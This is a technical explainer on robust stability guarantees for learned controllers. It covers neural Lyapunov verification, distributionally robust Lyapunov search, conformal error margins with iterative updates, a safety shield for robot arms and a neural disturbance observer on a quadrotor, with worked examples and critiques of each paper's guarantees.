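$$\nabla V^{\mathsf T}f(x,\pi(x)) + \|\nabla V^{\mathsf T}G\|\,\varepsilon(x) \le -\omega(x)$$

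at every state outside a small ball around the equilibrium, where $\omega$ is positive away from the equilibrium. The second term on the left is the most that the disturbance can add to $V'$, like $2e|x|$ in the first calculation. If $V$ satisfies the condition, every trajectory that starts in the certified set ends up near the equilibrium and stays there.

Both networks have a fixed maximum slope, whatever their weights. If the activation functions are smooth, this also limits how sharply $V$ can curve, which speeds up verification. On a plant with $n$ states, a verifier that uses only the slope limit may need $10^n$ times as many boxes to make its bounds ten times tighter. If it also uses the curvature limit, the factor is $10^{n/2}$, which for four states is 100 instead of 10,000.

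Wei and colleagues certified 72% of the region under study for a pendulum with an oscillating external torque and uncertain friction. An LQR achieved 23% and an earlier neural method 29%. Checking the decrease condition took under a second for the pendulum, about 13 seconds for a cart-pole, eight minutes for a quadrotor with six states, and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight states.

A designer who knows a bound on the model error can treat that error as the disturbance. Suppose the plant is $x' = ax + bu$, the model has $a = b = 1$, and the true $a$ and $b$ are within 0.2 and 0.1 of those values, respectively. The law $u = -1.5x$ then has a model error of at most $0.2|x| + 0.1 \cdot 1.5|x| = 0.35|x|$. This is below the limit of $0.5|x|$, so the law stabilises every plant in the range. A steeper controller increases the second term because the error in $b$ is multiplied by a larger input.

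When only a few physical parameters are uncertain, checking their extreme values can be enough. A pendulum's acceleration depends linearly on one divided by its mass, so for a given controller and $V$, the rate of change of $V$ does too. If $V$ falls at a state for both the lightest and the heaviest pendulum, it also falls there for every mass in between. The verification therefore doesn't need to treat mass as an extra dimension. For parameters that enter the equations in more complicated ways, Wei and colleagues propose searching over states and parameters together.

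Obtaining the bound $\varepsilon$ is a separate problem, left to system identification. The bound has to hold throughout the region, including where nobody has collected data. If it holds with 95% confidence, so does the stability guarantee. In operation, a rise in $V$ outside the excluded ball, or a measured motion that differs from the model by more than $\varepsilon(x)$, would show that the bound is wrong.

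### Disturbances known only from samples

A designer may have only a few recorded disturbances instead of a bound on them. *Distributionally Robust Lyapunov Function Search Under Uncertainty* (Long, Yi and colleagues, 2022) looks for a Lyapunov function $V$ that remains valid if the disturbances later follow a different distribution. The plant is $x' = f(x) + \sum_j d_j(x)\xi_j$, where the $\xi_j$ are random. At each state, $V$ must fall with probability at least $1 - \beta$ under every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $R$ of the recorded samples. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

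When $\beta$ is at most one divided by the number of samples, a sufficient condition is that every sample $\xi^{(i)}$ satisfies

$$V'(x,\xi^{(i)}) + \frac{R}{\beta}\max_j|\nabla V^{\mathsf T}d_j(x)| \le -\epsilon\|x\|^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In effect, $V$ has to fall even if any sample moves by $R/\beta$, because a shift of average size $R$ can carry a fraction $\beta$ of the probability that far. With $R = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each sample may move by 2.5.

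Long and colleagues tested the idea with nine samples on a two-state plant, using two versions that differed in how the disturbance acted. The table gives the share of 5,000 new disturbances for which $V$ did not fall at some of the tested states.

| Form of $V$ and training | Version 1, uniform | Version 1, Gaussian | Version 2, uniform | Version 2, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, no disturbances | 14.28% | 12.14% | 100% | 100% |
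| Polynomial, samples only | 11.78% | 8.30% | 0% | 5.10% |
| Polynomial, robust | 0.02% | 5.24% | 0% | 1.64% |
| Network, no disturbances | 31.80% | 16.66% | 100% | 100% |
| Network, samples only | 1.82% | 6.24% | 0% | 1.26% |
| Network, robust | 0% | 3.22% | 0% | 0.72% |

The robust versions did best or tied for best in every test, but the guarantee covers none of these tests. In three of them, the average disturbance moved by a total of 2 to 4 units, while $R$ was 0.25 or 0.15. In the fourth, the average stayed the same, but no set of nine samples comes within 0.3 of that uniform distribution. The table is therefore encouraging evidence about shifts larger than the guarantee covers.

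The guarantee limits the chance that $V$ rises at any one state, but the chance that it rises somewhere can be higher than that limit. The guarantee applies only to the polynomial version, because the network is trained with a hinge loss at sampled states. Engineers could compare disturbances recorded in operation with the original samples, but nine samples are too few to measure the distance between two distributions accurately.

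### Error bounds that depend on the controller

Conformal prediction turns test runs into a probabilistic error bound. The designer runs the controller many times, lists the largest model error from each run, and picks a value near the top of that list. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error will probably be below that value. The designer can use this value as the margin $m$ in a Lyapunov condition, or in a similar condition that keeps the state in a safe set.

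However, a new margin changes the controller, which changes the states the system visits and therefore the model error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a safe system unsafe. In the paper's example, the model is $x' = u$, the true plant is $x' = -(1 + x)u$, and the state must stay above zero. The test runs start between 0 and 1 and use $u = -0.3$, which raises the true state, so every run is safe.

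The 90% error bound from two-unit runs is about 1.34. With this margin, the new controller applies $u = 1.34 - 0.5x$, which would push the state up if the model were right. But the input has the wrong sign in the model, so the state falls below zero from every starting point. A larger margin would make it fall faster.

To avoid this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the margin in rounds and add a budget for the shift that each update causes. Suppose that changing the margin from $m_j$ to $m_{j+1}$ can raise the largest error in a run by at most $s|m_{j+1} - m_j|$. If $q_j$ is the bound measured under the current controller, the next margin has to satisfy

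$$m_{j+1} \ge q_j + s\,|m_{j+1} - m_j|$$

With $s = 0.3$, a current margin of 1 and a measured bound of 0.5, the smallest permitted margin is 0.615. The 0.115 above the measured bound covers the largest increase in error that the update can cause. The explicit update rule requires $s < 1$, and the convergence proof requires $s < 1/3$.

In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the margin was meant to cover the error in 90% of runs. A margin measured once covered it in 66.8% of runs, one remeasured each round without a budget in 87.2%, and the one with the budget in 99.8%. But the robot stayed safe in every run with all three methods, so the better coverage did not prevent any collisions in this test. On a pendulum, the margin measured once also worked well, while a controller with no margin failed to meet the stability condition.

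The guarantee covers runs of a fixed length on an unchanged plant, with starting states from the same distribution. Calculating $s$ requires a bound on how sharply the unknown plant responds to its state and input, and $s$ grows exponentially with the length of the run. Each round provides a check, because if the measured error exceeds the margin in too many runs, the budget was too small or the plant has changed. By then, however, the robot has already made those runs with an inadequate margin.

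### A shield with a margin for model error

Cirrincione and Fagiolini put such a margin into a projection layer for robot arms, which relies on a learned model of the arm's motion. Let $\delta$ be the largest error of the model and $L_V$ the steepest slope of $V$ in the operating region. The layer then requires

$$V'_{\text{model}} + \alpha V \le -L_V\delta$$

The model error can raise $V'$ by at most $L_V\delta$, so the true arm should still satisfy $V' \le -\alpha V$. The paper's conservative value for $L_V$ is 600, so a model error of 0.01 requires $V$ to fall faster by 6 at every state.

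This condition requires $V'_{\text{model}}$ to be $-L_V\delta$ or lower, so it can't hold at the equilibrium, where the slope of $V$ is zero and $V'_{\text{model}}$ is therefore zero whatever the torque. The required input grows without limit as the state approaches the equilibrium. For the plant $x' = u + w$ with $V = x^2$ and $L_V\delta = 0.1$, the input at $x = 0.01$ must be about −5 or lower. The paper's theorem states that the system converges exponentially to zero, but its proof is valid only where a suitable torque exists. A designer could use the slope of $V$ at the current state instead of $L_V$, and stop enforcing the condition within a small ball around the equilibrium.

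In practice $\delta$ is also an estimate, because training provides only an average error. Cirrincione and Fagiolini acknowledge that a strong disturbance may push the arm out of the region where the bounds apply. On a simulated arm with two joints, tracking error fell by 41% with ordinary friction and by 24% with stronger friction, and they attribute most of the gain to the learned $V$. These figures come from the centre of the training distribution, so they do not measure performance with unfamiliar payloads.

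The training algorithm updates its estimate of $\delta$ from recent data. A controller could do the same in operation, but the estimate would rise only after the arm had moved with too small a margin.

### Estimating the error in flight

A controller can also measure the model error and cancel it. Let $f = x' - x - u$ be the part of the motion that the model $x' = x + u$ does not explain, and let an estimate $\hat f$ follow it with some lag:

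$$\hat f' = \omega(f - \hat f), \qquad u = -1.5x - \hat f$$

On the plant $x' = ax + u$, this loop is stable for every $a$ below $1.5 + \omega$, so an estimator with $\omega = 5$ raises the limit from 1.5 to 6.5. Noise and delays restrict how large $\omega$ can be.

*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) combines such an estimator, called an extended state observer, with a neural network on a real quadrotor. Close to the ground, the air pushed down by the rotors disturbs the landing. The network predicts this disturbance from the drone's motion, thrust and tilt, and the observer corrects the network's errors. The researchers trained the network on landings over flat ground, then tested it next to a slope and in a fast figure-eight near the ground. The table gives the altitude error in centimetres.

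| Controller | Flat landing | Landing by a slope | Figure-eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.95 | not reported | 4.08 |
| With network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| With estimator | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| With both | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |
| With both, retrained | not applicable | not applicable | 0.89 |

Near the slope, the controller that used the network without an estimator oscillated much more than it did on flat ground. The controller with both a network and an estimator landed successfully, although its error varied widely over the five trials. In the figure-eight flight, adding the network made the conventional controller perform worse. Another neural controller without such a correction became unstable in the figure-eight and could not finish the flight.

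On both unfamiliar tasks, the estimator did better without the network. Limiting how sharply the network's output could change with its input reduced the harm. Lowering this limit from 1 to 0.5 cut the error next to the slope from 1.53 to 0.63 centimetres, but raised it on flat ground from 0.37 to 0.71. A limit of 2 was worse in both settings.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the errors stay bounded if the network's slope is small enough relative to the strength of the controller and the estimator. They don't report the gains they used in flight, so readers can't check whether their drone meets this condition. The proof also assumes that the disturbance changes at a limited rate. When the disturbance includes model error, as it does here, that rate depends on how fast the drone moves. The proof therefore partly assumes what it is meant to show, that the motion stays bounded.

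The estimator's correction also continuously measures how wrong the network is. Zhang and colleagues used it to retrain the network on 30 seconds of figure-eight flight, which reduced the error from 4.09 to 0.89 centimetres. A controller could also reduce the network's influence whenever the correction becomes large. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but the results near the slope and in the figure-eight suggest it would have helped before retraining.
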